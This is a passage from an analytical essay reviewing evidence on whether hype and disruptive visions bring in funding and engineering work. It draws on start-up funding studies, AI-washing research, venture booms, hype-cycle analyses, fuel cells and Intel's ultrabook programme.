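The researchers drew 918 Israeli start-ups founded between 2013 and 2016 from a database that investors use to find companies. Two assistants read each start-up's vision statement and scored it on whether it promised drastic change, contrasted the future with a deficient present, and proposed a completely different way of meeting a market's needs. The researchers dropped a fourth item, about enabling an entirely new function, because the assistants disagreed on it so often. They controlled for each start-up's age and sector, its founders' experience, and several other factors.

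Only 14.8 percent of the start-ups had received a first round of funding. A start-up whose vision was one standard deviation more disruptive than average, a moderately large difference, had 22 percent higher odds of getting one, a result just within the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048). Among start-ups that got funding, those with visions that much more disruptive received 24 percent less. The difference was $87,000 in a typical seed round, the earliest kind, and $361,000 in a typical Series A, the larger round that usually follows. Start-ups that advertised past achievements, by contrast, tended to get funding more often and to get more of it.

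For a start-up with an average chance, 22 percent higher odds means going from 14.8 percent to about 17.5 percent. Multiplying the better chance by the smaller amount gives roughly 10 percent less money on average. The estimates are too imprecise to establish a loss, but they offer no sign that bolder visions raised the total. (The data cover only first rounds, and investors may have added more later to the start-ups that did well.)

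Van Balen and colleagues then ran a randomised experiment, which addresses the objection that bolder founders may simply have better companies. They recruited people with some investment experience online and kept the 203 who passed attention checks. Each participant read one of four profiles of an invented company, ProSearch. The profiles differed only in whether the vision was disruptive and whether the company promoted its achievements. Participants imagined managing $500,000 and chose between leaving it in the bank at 5 percent interest and investing some of it in ProSearch, which offered a 20 percent share for $100,000. Everyone, including those who had declined to invest, then said how much they would pay for that share.

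The disruptive vision raised the odds of investing by 110 percent. It also made people think the company more likely to achieve something extraordinary, such as returning ten times their money, and people who expected this more strongly were also more willing to invest. With this expectation held constant, the disruptive vision reduced the amount they offered by 25 percent.

The researchers explain the pattern by treating an early investment as an option, a right to act later without an obligation to do so. A small first investment buys a stake in the company and a chance to put in more once its prospects are clearer. A disruptive vision makes the best outcome look bigger, which matters a great deal to investors who expect one success to pay for many failures. It also makes the outcome less certain, which is a reason to keep the first investment small.

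The experiment supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. Participants named a price for a fixed 20 percent share, so a lower figure means they valued the company less, not that they chose a smaller stake. The money was imaginary, and only 27 percent of participants had ever invested in a new venture. Still, this is the best evidence here that a vision can change a funding decision when everything else about a company stays the same.

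### Changing the label but not the business

In the late 1990s many companies gave themselves internet names. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that their shares rose by about 74 percent, after adjusting for the market as a whole, in the ten days around the announcement. The increase was similar whether or not the company did much business online. This is close to an experiment on labels, except that managers chose when to change the name and presumably did so when investors were keenest. *What's in a name.com?* (Lee, 2001) also found large increases, but they were bigger when the company had made other strategic changes, so investors gave some weight to those changes as well as to the name.

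In April 2026, the shoe company Allbirds, which had sold its shoe business the month before, said it would become NewBird AI and rent out computing power. It had no experience in the field (Fortune, 2026). Its shares rose 582 percent in a day, according to Montgomery Investment Management's *Allbirds pivots to AI mania*. The company announced $50 million of new financing at the same time, so investors were reacting to more than the new name.

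A higher share price gives a company more money to spend on engineering only if the company sells new shares or borrows more easily, because ordinary share trades only move money between shareholders. In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) examined whether companies that talk about artificial intelligence go on to invest in it, using a sample of 721 US companies outside the technology sector between 2016 and 2024. Li measured talk from executives' prepared remarks to investors, and investment by counting the jobs on employees' résumés that involved AI.

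Companies that talked more about AI also hired more AI staff, but mostly because large, well-funded companies did both. When a company talked about AI more than usual, it did not hire more AI staff over the next two years. Talk predicted hiring before 2019, but the link weakened afterwards. A company can also invest in AI by buying it from a supplier, in which case it may need few specialists. Li tried to exclude talk about outsourced work for this reason, and also found that hiring predicted AI patents while talk did not.

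A newer version of the study, which Li presented in January 2026, finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk raises the share price by 0.2 percent immediately, but that this becomes a loss of 1.9 percent within a year. The 2025 version had found a lasting gain, and a later penalty only for companies that did no AI hiring. The long-run effect therefore seems to depend on how one measures talk. The newer version also covers companies about to sell new shares, when a high share price brings in more cash. These companies sharply increased their AI talk in the week before the sale without hiring more AI staff, and their share prices rose about seven times as much as usual in response to this talk.

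Some founders have allegedly gone further and lied. According to Risk Management Magazine's *Criminally Overhyped* (2026), US authorities accused the former head of the shopping app Nate of trying to defraud investors of $40 million with inflated claims about its AI, and the head of the recruitment firm Joonko of taking at least $21 million with the help of fake testimonials. Such cases suggest that false claims can attract money, but not how often they do, because founders whose lies attract no money seldom end up in court.

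An AI label doesn't always bring more money. *Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?* (2026) reports average funding of $115 million for start-ups classed as AI companies and $118 million for others. Such large sums suggest that the sample consists of unusually successful companies, so the comparison is weak evidence about new start-ups. In *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools?*, Impink and Wright studied software start-ups that used generative AI to develop products, rather than merely claiming to. These start-ups raised 15 percent less than similar companies, but those aiming at broad markets raised 30 percent more if they had adopted the technology within six months of its release. Early adoption seems to have helped them raise money until competitors could offer the same thing.

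### What investors fund in a boom

*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) tested whether investors in a boom become careless and back worse companies, as is usually thought, or instead back riskier ones. In both cases more of the companies should fail, but those that succeed should do less well if investors are backing worse companies and better if they are backing riskier ones.

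Researchers followed 12,285 US start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004, tracking them until the end of 2010. They called a market "hot" when investors were funding many start-ups in the same quarter. A start-up's chance of bankruptcy rose from 20 percent if it was first funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to 35 percent in a fairly busy one (the 75th). Among start-ups that went public, those funded in busier quarters were worth $54 million more on the day they listed. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more. The results on failure and value held when the researchers left out the peak of the dotcom boom.

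This is more consistent with the companies being riskier than with their being worse. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also found that the same investors changed what they backed, so the arrival of inexperienced investors in good times does not fully explain the pattern. Experienced investors had the larger successes. The researchers suspect that only these investors made money from the riskier bets, though they did not have the data to calculate this properly.

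It is harder to tell whether the money changed the investors' choices, because a risky new technology could attract the money in the first place. To separate these two explanations, the researchers used the amounts that buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into private investment funds as a group, so money tends to flow into buyout and venture funds together. But the invention of a new kind of search engine matters little to a buyout fund that wants to improve an old manufacturer. Venture investment that rises along with earlier buyout fund-raising is therefore more likely to reflect a surplus of money than a supply of exciting inventions. When the researchers used only that part of the variation, the link with risk became stronger.

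It is quite possible that a general mood of optimism both brings money into buyout funds and makes venture investors bolder two years later, in which case the method fails. Still, Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf likewise stress in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, a review of later research, that booms can change which companies get funded, regardless of the opportunities available. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's result is the most encouraging so far for the five-step claim, since patents are at least a rough sign of engineering. But they counted deals, not publicity, so they do not show that anyone's vision started the boom.

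### Who gets the money, and how much there is

Evidence that bold applicants get more money does not show that research as a whole gets more. If 100 researchers compete for 20 grants and one wins by writing more boldly, somebody else loses. If the other 99 copy the style, there are still 20 grants. In the terms of the five-step claim, the winner's money is extra for the winner but displaced from other applicants. The growth in promotional words since 1985 could be partly due to this competition, although the NIH also invites such words by asking reviewers to score applications on significance and innovation.

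Scientists' repeated promises of breakthroughs could persuade Congress to increase the NIH's total budget. None of the grant studies tests this, because they compare applicants competing for the same budget.

Venture capital has no fixed budget, so a boom can add projects without removing any. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot times "everything that would have been funded before gets funded", along with more radical projects. That would mean extra money for start-ups, but much of it comes from pension funds and endowments, which could have invested it in established companies that also do research. Researchers would have to track the budgets of whole fields, including those nobody was promoting, to find out whether a vision raises research spending overall.

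## Studies that follow many technologies through hype and disappointment

Few researchers have tracked the budgets of whole fields, but many have tracked the excitement around them, usually to test whether technologies go through the peak, disappointment and recovery of Gartner's hype cycle. The answer matters because defenders of hype often treat the disappointment as temporary. If most technologies recover, money spent at the peak has a fair chance of paying off later. Otherwise, the case for hype depends on whether useful work survives when a technology falls out of favour.

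### What researchers count

Most studies measure hype by counting news articles, internet searches or patents. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, argue that such studies mostly confirm that hype exists without explaining it. The counts are also ambiguous. A technology can be in the news because people expect a lot from it or because of an accident such as a fire. Patents reflect engineering work as well as excitement, so a researcher who uses them to measure hype can't also use them to measure what the hype achieved.

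Some researchers therefore read the articles. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, coded 208 articles about AI from three US newspapers. Melton, Axsen and Sperling (2016), in *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation*, used 963 *New York Times* articles about alternatives to petrol cars, and subtracted the number of negative statements about each technology from the number of positive ones. Their five coders agreed 86 to 92 percent of the time, but agreement was only fair to moderate after correcting for chance. Melton and colleagues called any surge of increasingly favourable coverage hype, whether or not the praise was exaggerated.

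The other option is to use Gartner's own judgments. Its analysts place each technology at a point on the curve. In 2015, for example, they put autonomous vehicles at the peak. Gartner publishes around 100 of these charts a year, covering about 1,900 technologies, according to Hashemi and colleagues. But using them to test the hype cycle is somewhat circular, because the analysts start from a curve on which every trough leads to a recovery.

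### How many technologies follow the curve

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined the 46 technologies in Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. They checked tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it against counts of news articles and search requests. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended basing it on a mathematical model, so that analysts could calculate a technology's position on the hype cycle.

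*Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found that the patterns of hype varied a lot. These cases show that technologies don't all follow one curve, but three are too few to estimate how many do. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) reviewed the evidence for the model and suggested looking for episodes of hype within the ordinary S-shaped curve of adoption, which climbs slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

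People outside universities have made the only real attempts to estimate what percentage of technologies follow the hype cycle. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and published the results as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He came to believe that the median technology does not follow the cycle (quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). He thought people believe in the cycle because they look at technologies now in use, remember the early excitement about them, and forget the other technologies.

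The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. If both estimates describe the same technologies, about 50 out of every 100 fall into the trough and 20 of those recover. The other 50 never fall into it, and some of them spread without a bust, as cloud computing did.

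These numbers are rough. Ethan Mollick, the historian of Moore's law, told The Economist that Gartner's placements are "vibe-based data". Six in ten is also a little too pessimistic, because a technology that has not recovered may still do so. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong to support the usual reassurance that a disappointing technology is merely in its trough. An academic review of the model, *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* (Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues, 2025), also found multiple inconsistencies, and noted that academic writers see the hype cycle differently from people in industry.

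### Fuel cells after the excitement

A technology can miss its target and still produce useful work. Researchers have examined this most closely for fuel cells, which generate electricity by combining hydrogen with oxygen. In 1999 DaimlerChrysler, Ford and General Motors announced that they would have hydrogen cars on sale by 2004, and Toyota and Honda made similar announcements in 2001. In 2003 President George W. Bush proposed $1.3 billion of research funding and said that the first car driven by a child born that day might be powered by hydrogen. Practically no hydrogen cars had reached the US market by 2013, and by 2015 Toyota and Hyundai were leasing a limited number there.

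The order of events fits poorly with the five-step claim. Melton and colleagues found that the largest carmakers showed about 15 hydrogen prototypes a year between 1999 and 2003, when the *New York Times* was publishing at most 11 articles a year on the subject. Coverage was most favourable later, from 2004 to 2007. So press excitement did not prompt the prototypes, though the companies' own promises might have. Prototypes are also uncertain evidence of engineering work, because a company may build one mainly for publicity.

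A hybrid car can fill up at an ordinary petrol station, but a hydrogen car needs hydrogen stations, which nobody will build unless they expect the cars. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compared what carmakers said about hybrids and fuel cells with what they did, and concluded that the need for new infrastructure gives companies a strong incentive to raise expectations. This is the coordination problem again, but hydrogen cars also posed a research problem that announcements could not solve. According to SCI's *Renewed faith in fuel cells*, in the 1990s the cars would start only above freezing, because ice damaged the electrode.

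Engineers eventually fixed the problem by changing the materials and structure of the cell's membrane or by keeping water out of the system, and this work produced many of the field's patents. Daimler launched its first fleet of fuel cell cars in 2009. That year the US energy secretary, Steven Chu, told Congress that hydrogen cars were unlikely to reach a mass market within 20 years. Some engineering continued after the deadline, but Bakker and Budde report in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes* that after ten years of hype hydrogen researchers struggled to get funding, especially from private sources, and felt they were suffering for their own earlier promises.

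Fuel cells that supply heat and power to buildings had a separate hype, which peaked in the German-speaking press in 2001. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published 120 articles on fuel cells that year, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997. Expectations then fell sharply. *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) examines how different kinds of organisation reacted. Two members of the team had already found that development work largely continued. The number of one-off conferences peaked a year after press coverage and then fell somewhat, while regular conference series continued. Siemens and several utilities abandoned a joint project in 2002, but only because nobody sold a gas turbine small enough for it.

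The researchers offered two explanations. First, people had lowered their hopes for fuel cells but were still interested in the broader energy problems that fuel cells might help to solve. Second, during the hype, supporters had turned promises into requirements, as van Lente's theory predicts, and had begun to build institutions that outlived the excitement. Bakker and Budde (2012), in *Technological hype and disappointment*, likewise found that the disappointment over hydrogen did the most damage where high expectations had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments.

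This is fairly good evidence for step 3. It also suggests, for step 4, that a burst of attention may leave more behind if people use it to set up something that doesn't depend on attention. IEA Advanced Fuel Cells' *Stationary fuel cell applications market trends 2021* (2024) counts more than 314,000 fuel cells installed under Japan's ENE-FARM programme for homes, at prices that have fallen to $7,000 for one type and $8,800 for another. Europe has about 4,100. Installations in both places depended on subsidies and public programmes, so we can't tell how much the hype contributed without a comparable technology that received the same support but no publicity.

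### From one fuel to the next

Attention in the *New York Times* moved from methanol and natural gas in the late 1980s to battery cars in the early 1990s, then to hybrids, hydrogen and biofuels in the 2000s, and finally back to plug-in cars. Melton and colleagues also collected the US Department of Energy's annual funding for several of these technologies.

| Technology | Funding as excitement grew | Funding afterwards |
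|---|---|---|
| Battery cars, first wave | $17 million (1990) to $102 million (1995) | Fell by half by 2003 |
| Hydrogen and fuel cells | $65 million (2000) to $330 million (2007) | Less than a third of the 2007 level by 2013 |
| Biofuels | $90 million (2006) to $196 million (2007) | Stable at around $200 million |
| Plug-in cars, second wave | Tripled from 2006 to $142 million (2010) | Attention still high in 2013 |

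The figures in the table only partly support the idea that each new favourite took money from the last. Battery research lost about $51 million a year between 1995 and 2003, and hydrogen gained $265 million a year between 2000 and 2007. Even if hydrogen had taken every dollar that batteries lost, this would explain less than a fifth of its gain. Biofuels kept their funding after the press lost interest, so funding does not always fall when press attention does.

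Much of the support for battery cars had come from a California rule that 2 percent of each large carmaker's sales had to be zero-emission vehicles by 1998. Carmakers persuaded the state to relax and delay the rule in 1996, three years before the hydrogen promises. Disappointment with batteries therefore helps to explain the enthusiasm for hydrogen, which is the reverse of hydrogen displacing batteries. Hydrogen may still have delayed the return to batteries, because in 2003 California let carmakers comply by building fuel cell vehicles, without improving a battery. Any resulting loss to battery research would not appear in a federal budget.

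Fuel cell and battery cars continued to compete when enthusiasm shifted towards batteries. *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations* (2019) found that those steering fuel cell development had to adapt as expectations for battery cars rose.

Melton and colleagues warn that governments that keep changing which technologies they favour can delay or even reverse learning, as teams break up and skills fade. They do not claim to know whether hype helped or harmed these technologies overall. Sperling called hype "a highly inefficient, but natural, phenomenon" in UC Davis's announcement of the study.

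Researchers rarely have all the data they would need to measure displacement properly. They would need budgets and staff numbers for the hyped field and its neighbours, from before the excitement to well after it. They would also need a case in which the hype began for reasons unrelated to the neighbours' prospects, since otherwise a neighbour may lose funding because of its own poor results, as batteries arguably did. Then they would have to estimate what the lost work would have been worth. Companies seldom publish spending by project, and unfunded proposals leave few records. Researchers who study hype also tend to begin with the hyped technology, so they often have no data on its neighbours.

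### Funk's objection to the usual measures

Patents and continuing projects show that people kept working, but the work may not have been useful. Jeffrey Funk, who taught the economics of new technologies at the National University of Singapore, made this argument in *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (2019). He noted that US patent applications had risen about sixfold since 1984 and US venture capital about sixfold since 2001, while the number of scientific papers had doubled in ten years. But over the longer run, productivity growth had slowed, and each researcher was producing less progress in drugs, crops and microprocessors. He concluded that patents, papers, share prices and venture funding are all "poor indicators of innovativeness".

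Nanotechnology is one of Funk's better examples. In 2001 the National Science Foundation forecast a market worth $1 trillion by 2015, and the US government spent more than $20 billion on the field. When Funk was writing, the market for its most-hyped products, graphene and carbon nanotubes, was far below $5 billion. He also argued that hype stops start-ups from pursuing alternative designs, a form of displacement inside a company. In Scientific American's *The Downside of Tech Hype*, he added that judging university programmes by the venture capital they attract or the start-ups they create makes the system easy to game.

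Funk prefers to judge a technology by whether customers use it, how its cost compares with the alternative's, and whether its cost and performance are improving. By that standard, patents on starting a fuel cell in the cold are weak evidence of value, and the falling price of Japan's home fuel cells is somewhat better evidence. His objection also weakens the finding that start-ups funded in busy markets had more patents, but it applies less to the finding that other inventors cited those patents more.

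The best reply to Funk is that some of his own evidence also measures the wrong thing. He relies heavily on the losses of companies such as Uber, but those losses leave out spillovers. The Economist gives the examples of Britain's railways, which companies finished with capital raised during a mania, and the fibre-optic cables telecoms firms laid before the crash of 2000. Slow productivity growth is not conclusive either, because it might have been even slower without the hype.

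Funk was also too sceptical about some individual technologies. He doubted the optimism about solar power, electric cars and driverless vehicles. By 2024 The Economist was listing solar power among the technologies that had grown with hardly a setback, and Waymo's driverless taxis are now in everyday use. But Funk had noted that the cost of car batteries was falling rapidly, which is the kind of evidence he recommends. His measures are better than his forecasts, and better than a patent count for testing step 4.

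### Technologies missing from the samples

Almost all of these studies begin with technologies that attracted attention, so they leave out the ones that succeeded quietly. *Worth Reading* (2020), a summary of Mullany's article, includes his lesson that nobody noticed some major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream. According to the writer David Gerard, the smartphone appeared on Gartner's chart in 2006 without ever having been at the peak. He also points out that technologies vanish from one year's chart to the next.

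Histories, by contrast, omit much of what people were once excited about. The Semantic Web was a plan to make web pages readable by software, so that programs could carry out tasks for their users. It set off a research boom between 2000 and 2010. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) reviewed 16 published charts of the history of artificial intelligence and found that none included the Semantic Web. Most of the charts show those years as a slump. Anyone using them to count how often hype leads to results would miss the money spent on the Semantic Web and anything useful that came out of it.

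An invented example shows why it matters which technologies a study starts with. Suppose publicity has no effect and a fifth of all technologies succeed. Of 50 hyped technologies, 10 succeed, and of 200 that nobody promoted, 40 succeed. A researcher who studies only the hyped ones finds 10 successes and may credit the hype. A historian who remembers those 10 and forgets the 40 hyped failures will think that hype nearly always works. Only a study that also includes the 200 unpromoted technologies can show that the success rates are equal.

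A sample like that would have to come from a list made before the publicity began, such as every project a funding agency supported in a given year. Gartner's charts can't supply it, because analysts usually add a technology only after it has attracted some notice.

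## The history of ultrabooks and comparable consumer products

The ultrabook is a useful case because Intel published its targets and two of the managers responsible later described their methods. The managers had reason to present the effort as a success, so their account is more reliable about what Intel did than about the results.

### Thin laptops before the ultrabook

By 2006 laptop sales had been growing for over a decade, but *The Ultrabook Idea's Thin Beginnings* (Tom's Hardware) describes laptop design at the time as nearly stagnant. Manufacturers competed mainly on price. By November 2011 the average Windows laptop cost just over $400, which left little profit to spend on new designs.

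Intel had already tried to interest manufacturers in thinner machines. In May 2007 it showed a 17-millimetre laptop, Mobile Metro, which never went into production. Apple's MacBook Air, which had an Intel processor, followed at the start of 2008. Tom's Hardware's *Ultrabook*, which draws on interviews with the Intel managers, reports that other companies then designed about 20 thin laptops around Intel's low-voltage chips. Hardly anyone bought them. Dell's Adamo XPS was 0.39 inches (10 millimetres) thick, but it cost $1,800, and Dell discontinued the line in 2010.

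In 2008 Intel was also about to launch Rich Creek 2, a standard laptop chassis similar to the standard formats for desktop computers. The reference designs were already finished when the recession arrived, but Intel cancelled the project to save money. Manufacturers remembered the cancellation when Intel next asked them to invest, although Rich Creek 2 was not specifically a plan for thin laptops. In the three-supplier game, the cancellation would have lowered everyone's estimate of p.

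Karen Regis, who ran ultrabook marketing at Intel, thought Apple had succeeded through focus and commitment. She also attributed other companies' failure to low volume, since a thin laptop that sells perhaps 100,000 units is expensive to make. Parts makers had the same difficulty. Hard drives 7 millimetres thick already existed, but they sold in small numbers, and each added about $10 to the cost of a laptop's parts and about $20 to its retail price. According to Tom's Hardware, thin parts of all kinds added roughly $200 to the retail price. The problem was almost purely one of coordination, because engineers knew how to make a thin laptop, and Apple was selling one, but the parts would get cheap only if many companies ordered them.

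### How Intel organised the suppliers

The May 2011 announcement set the public goal, which a specification turned into requirements. Intel had trademarked "ultrabook", so it could decide which laptops carried the name. According to UMPCPortal's *Ultrabook Ecosystem Technology Requirements* (2011), laptops with screens smaller than 14 inches could be at most 18 millimetres thick, and those with larger screens could be up to 21 millimetres. In May the limit had been "less than 20mm". The battery had to last at least five hours, and Intel recommended that the machine wake within seven seconds. According to Shim's *Tablets Impact the Notebook Market*, Intel wanted the price below $1,000 in 2011, $700 in 2012 and $600 in 2013.

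An ordinary laptop was about 35 millimetres thick. Intel's staff asked what stopped each part in the stack from being thinner.

- Batteries had to fit around the other components, so Intel proposed flat lithium-polymer packs that the owner could not remove.
- Screens needed glass 0.4 millimetres thick or less, which breaks easily in ordinary machinery. Panel makers devoted only a few percent of their production to it. LG Display offered another route, in which it designed each panel for a particular laptop and did away with separate covers.
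- Casings and keyboards needed redesigning too. For machines that converted into tablets, which need a more elaborate hinge, Intel suggested allowing only 2 millimetres of extra thickness.
- Storage was a compromise. Solid-state drives, which keep data on flash memory chips, are thinner and faster than spinning hard disks, but they were too expensive for a mainstream laptop. The specification recommended them and also allowed thin hard disks.
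- Processors were Intel's own job. It planned more efficient generations for 2012 and 2013, the second of them Haswell.

In August 2011 Intel's investment arm, Intel Capital, announced a $300 million fund for companies working on these parts and on related software. The fund is in principle the most direct link between the vision and engineering money, but it is unclear how much of it was additional. Intel planned to spend it over three to four years, or $75–100 million a year. In 2010, before the ultrabook existed, Intel Capital had invested $327 million in 119 deals, so it could have filled much of the new fund with investments it would have made anyway.

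Rob DeLine, who managed the ultrabook programme, said Intel would spend a similar amount again on marketing. That money would help to sell laptops, but it could also reassure suppliers before any laptops were on sale. A hard-drive maker deciding whether to retool could see that Intel would lose a great deal if it abandoned the project as it had abandoned Rich Creek 2.

DeLine's team visited the component makers one at a time and then invited them all to a symposium in Taiwan, where about 200 people spent several days together. He recalled each guest's reaction as "Oh, there's my competitor!" Unlike in the private visits, a battery maker could see that the screen and drive makers had come, and that they had seen the battery makers. Laptop manufacturers also attended. Intel later held the symposium again.

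The four tools depended on each other. Without the specification, suppliers might have made thin parts that didn't fit together, and without the meetings, each would have had to guess whether the others were following it. The fund lowered the cost of taking part, and the marketing gave suppliers some assurance that there would be customers. The tools could work even if nobody believed the 40 percent figure, although a modest target would probably have impressed suppliers less.

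### How far sales fell short

Commentators soon reported the 40 percent target in different ways. Intel's target was for ultrabooks to make up 40 percent of consumer laptops by the end of 2012. Fortune's *Are Ultrabooks dead on arrival* (2012) and Digital Trends' *Are Ultrabooks an epic failure?* (2012) both took it to cover all laptops, and the latter calculated that Intel must have expected about 90 million ultrabooks that year. The real target was much lower, because it excluded laptops bought by businesses and the share had to reach 40 percent only by December.

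The target was out of reach by the summer. Fortune reported in July that the category appeared stalled, but Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, said that ultrabooks looked on pace for 40 percent, according to eWeek's *Intel Lowers Forecast for 2012, Dogged by Weak PC Sales, Economy* (2012).

Research firms disagreed on how many ultrabooks there were, partly because they counted different things. ABI Research published two of the estimates below, a forecast in *Twenty-One Million Ultra-Portable Computers to Ship Globally in 2012* (2012) and a count in *Ultra-portable PCs Top 12 Percent of Notebook PC Market in 2013* (2014). Another comes from IHS iSuppli, as reported by IT-Online (2013).

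| Source | When | What it counted | Number for 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shim | Around the start of 2012 | Ultrabooks | 16.8 million (forecast) |
| Digital Trends, citing IDC | Mid-2012 | Ultrabooks | About 1 million (forecast) |
| ABI Research | Mid-2012 | Ultraportables | 21 million (forecast) |
| eWeek, citing IHS | October 2012 | Ultrabooks | 10.3 million (forecast, cut from 22 million) |
| IT-Online, citing IHS | Early 2013 | Ultrabooks and other very thin laptops | About 19 million |
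| ABI Research | January 2014 | Ultraportables, including the MacBook Air | About 11 million |

IHS put the 2012 market at 213.3 million mobile PCs, or about 53 million a quarter. As a rough estimate, if consumers bought half of them, Intel needed nearly 11 million ultrabook sales in the last quarter, but IHS's October forecast implied a little over 5 million. If the true number was 6 million and consumers bought every one, ultrabooks made up about 22 percent of consumer sales.

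Sales in US shops earlier in the year were far lower. The research firm NPD found that ultrabooks made up 11 percent of the Windows laptops that sold for $700 or more between January and May. Laptops in that price range were nearly 14 percent of all Windows laptop sales, so ultrabooks made up roughly 1.5 percent of the total.

Price was the most obvious obstacle. According to NPD, the average ultrabook cost $927 in those months, against $510 for the average Windows laptop. Intel could say it had kept the price under $1,000, but few people would call that mainstream. Thin parts added $200, which was only about half the difference. Shoppers had other reasons to hold back, including a weak economy, the coming release of Windows 8, and the option of buying an ordinary laptop and an iPad for the same money.

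IHS also blamed "nebulous marketing" and said the industry had failed to create enough excitement. This complicates a simple account in which hype drove the ultrabook's development. Intel persuaded suppliers and manufacturers, who produced dozens of designs, but did not persuade many shoppers.

The forecasters then made a similar mistake about 2013. IHS cut its ultrabook forecast for that year from 61 million to 44 million, and a few months later still expected the market share of very thin laptops to triple, from 9 to 28 percent. ABI Research later found that shipments of ultraportables had only doubled. In November 2013 their average price ranged from $940 to $1,540 across 24 countries, so only some models had fallen to the $600 that Intel had planned.

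### What changed in laptops afterwards

The market did eventually move to thin laptops. IDC forecast that "ultraslim" models would make up just over half of laptops in 2019. If these are roughly what Intel had in mind, ultrabooks reached the promised scale several years late.

Solid-state storage followed a similar course. The figures in this table come from StorageNewsletter's *74.5% of Notebook PCs With SSDs in 2019* (2020).

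| Year | Laptops with a solid-state drive | Price of a 128-gigabyte drive |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17% | $67 |
| 2017 | 49% | $41 |
| 2019 | 74% | $21 |

Battery life improved sooner. Digital Trends' *Three years of laptop battery life explored* (2015) used the same web-browsing test on every laptop the site reviewed. Average battery life rose from 3 hours 49 minutes in the second half of 2012 to 6 hours 21 minutes in early 2015. The median in 2015 was more than an hour below the average, so a typical machine gained less than these figures suggest. The reviewed laptops were also not a random sample of those people buy.

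Most of the early gain in battery life came from Haswell chips, which arrived in 2013. Of the laptops Digital Trends reviewed that year, only one without Haswell lasted more than six hours. The site's reviewer, Matthew Smith, called Haswell almost certainly the largest generational improvement in laptop battery life, although it made no difference under heavy workloads.

Manufacturers used some of the improvement in battery life to make laptops thinner. In Digital Trends' *In defense of laptop batteries*, a Dell employee says the company started to shrink its laptops once they could run all day. According to the same article, manufacturers switched to flat battery pouches because of demand for thinner machines, which Intel had asked suppliers for in 2011.

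These gains had drawbacks. According to Smith in *Laptop performance stalled*, Intel cut power use so aggressively that processor speed suffered. Sealed batteries and parts soldered to the circuit board also made the machines harder for owners to repair or upgrade. These drawbacks are small compared with the harm a badly supervised car can cause, and buyers could avoid them by choosing thicker laptops while shops still stocked them.

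Intel kept using the same method after the ultrabook label faded. In 2019 it started Project Athena, which had its own specification and laboratories where parts makers could test components for power use. The next year it gave the Evo brand to qualifying laptops, which had to wake in under a second and run for at least nine hours in ordinary use. TechRadar's *Smaller, lighter, faster* says that the ultrabook rules had cut the permitted wake time from seven seconds to three, so Evo tightened the requirement further. Intel repeated this way of organising suppliers, which is mild evidence that it worked, though a company may also repeat a programme because it helps sell processors.

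### Whether laptops would have become thin anyway

Apple, cheaper flash memory and tablets could each explain much of the same change.

Apple's influence is the hardest to separate from Intel's, because Intel was largely copying Apple. Shimpi (2011), in *Intel Announces Ultrabook Fund, $300M to Kick off Innovation*, summed up the ultrabook as a MacBook Air for all manufacturers. Apple had been making its laptops thinner for years. Snell (2020), in *Fun With Charts*, notes that Apple boasted of a one-inch laptop in 2001 and that its average laptop was half as thick by 2020. In 2011, Tom's Hardware complained in *Intel Ultrabook* that everyone expected thinner laptops anyway.

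Flash prices explain the growth of solid-state storage better than Intel's campaign. Most of the growth came after 2014, when few people were still talking about ultrabooks, and it slowed when prices rose. DRAMeXchange (2018) reported that 45 percent of laptops had a solid-state drive in 2017, fewer than expected, because high prices had made manufacturers cautious. If the ultrabook had created a lasting habit of using these drives, a temporary price rise should have mattered less.

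Tablets gave every PC company a reason to improve its laptops. DisplaySearch expected manufacturers to ship over 72 million tablets in 2011, nearly all with processors based on designs from Intel's rival ARM. Shim describes the ultrabook as a direct response to tablets. Tablets also used thin glass, flat batteries and flash memory, so tablet makers would have paid for some of the same manufacturing experience without Intel's help.

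The credit for the Haswell processor belongs to Intel's engineering rather than its ultrabook publicity. Intel showed Haswell running several programs on stage in September 2011, four months after the ultrabook announcement, according to Intel's *Personal Computing Transformed*. Designing a processor takes years, so Intel must have funded most of this work before it had an ultrabook to promote. Intel had also been selling 17-watt laptop processors when mainstream ones used 35 watts, and some of the later efficiency gain came from manufacturers choosing these existing chips.

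Other details do suggest that Intel's campaign made a difference. Apple had already been selling the MacBook Air for three years, and Dell and others had tried to follow without making a profit, so Apple's example alone had not been enough. Thin hard drives were expensive because few were ordered, a problem Intel worked on. LG Display was among the first to offer a screen that stops refreshing when the picture is still, which came out of a technique Intel had demonstrated. According to the trade magazine TWICE, 5.9 million of the 11.5 million solid-state drives shipped worldwide in the first quarter of 2013 went into ultrabooks and other very thin laptops. That figure may include Apple's machines, and some of the drives were small ones used alongside a hard disk, but thin laptops still appear to have been an important early market for flash storage.

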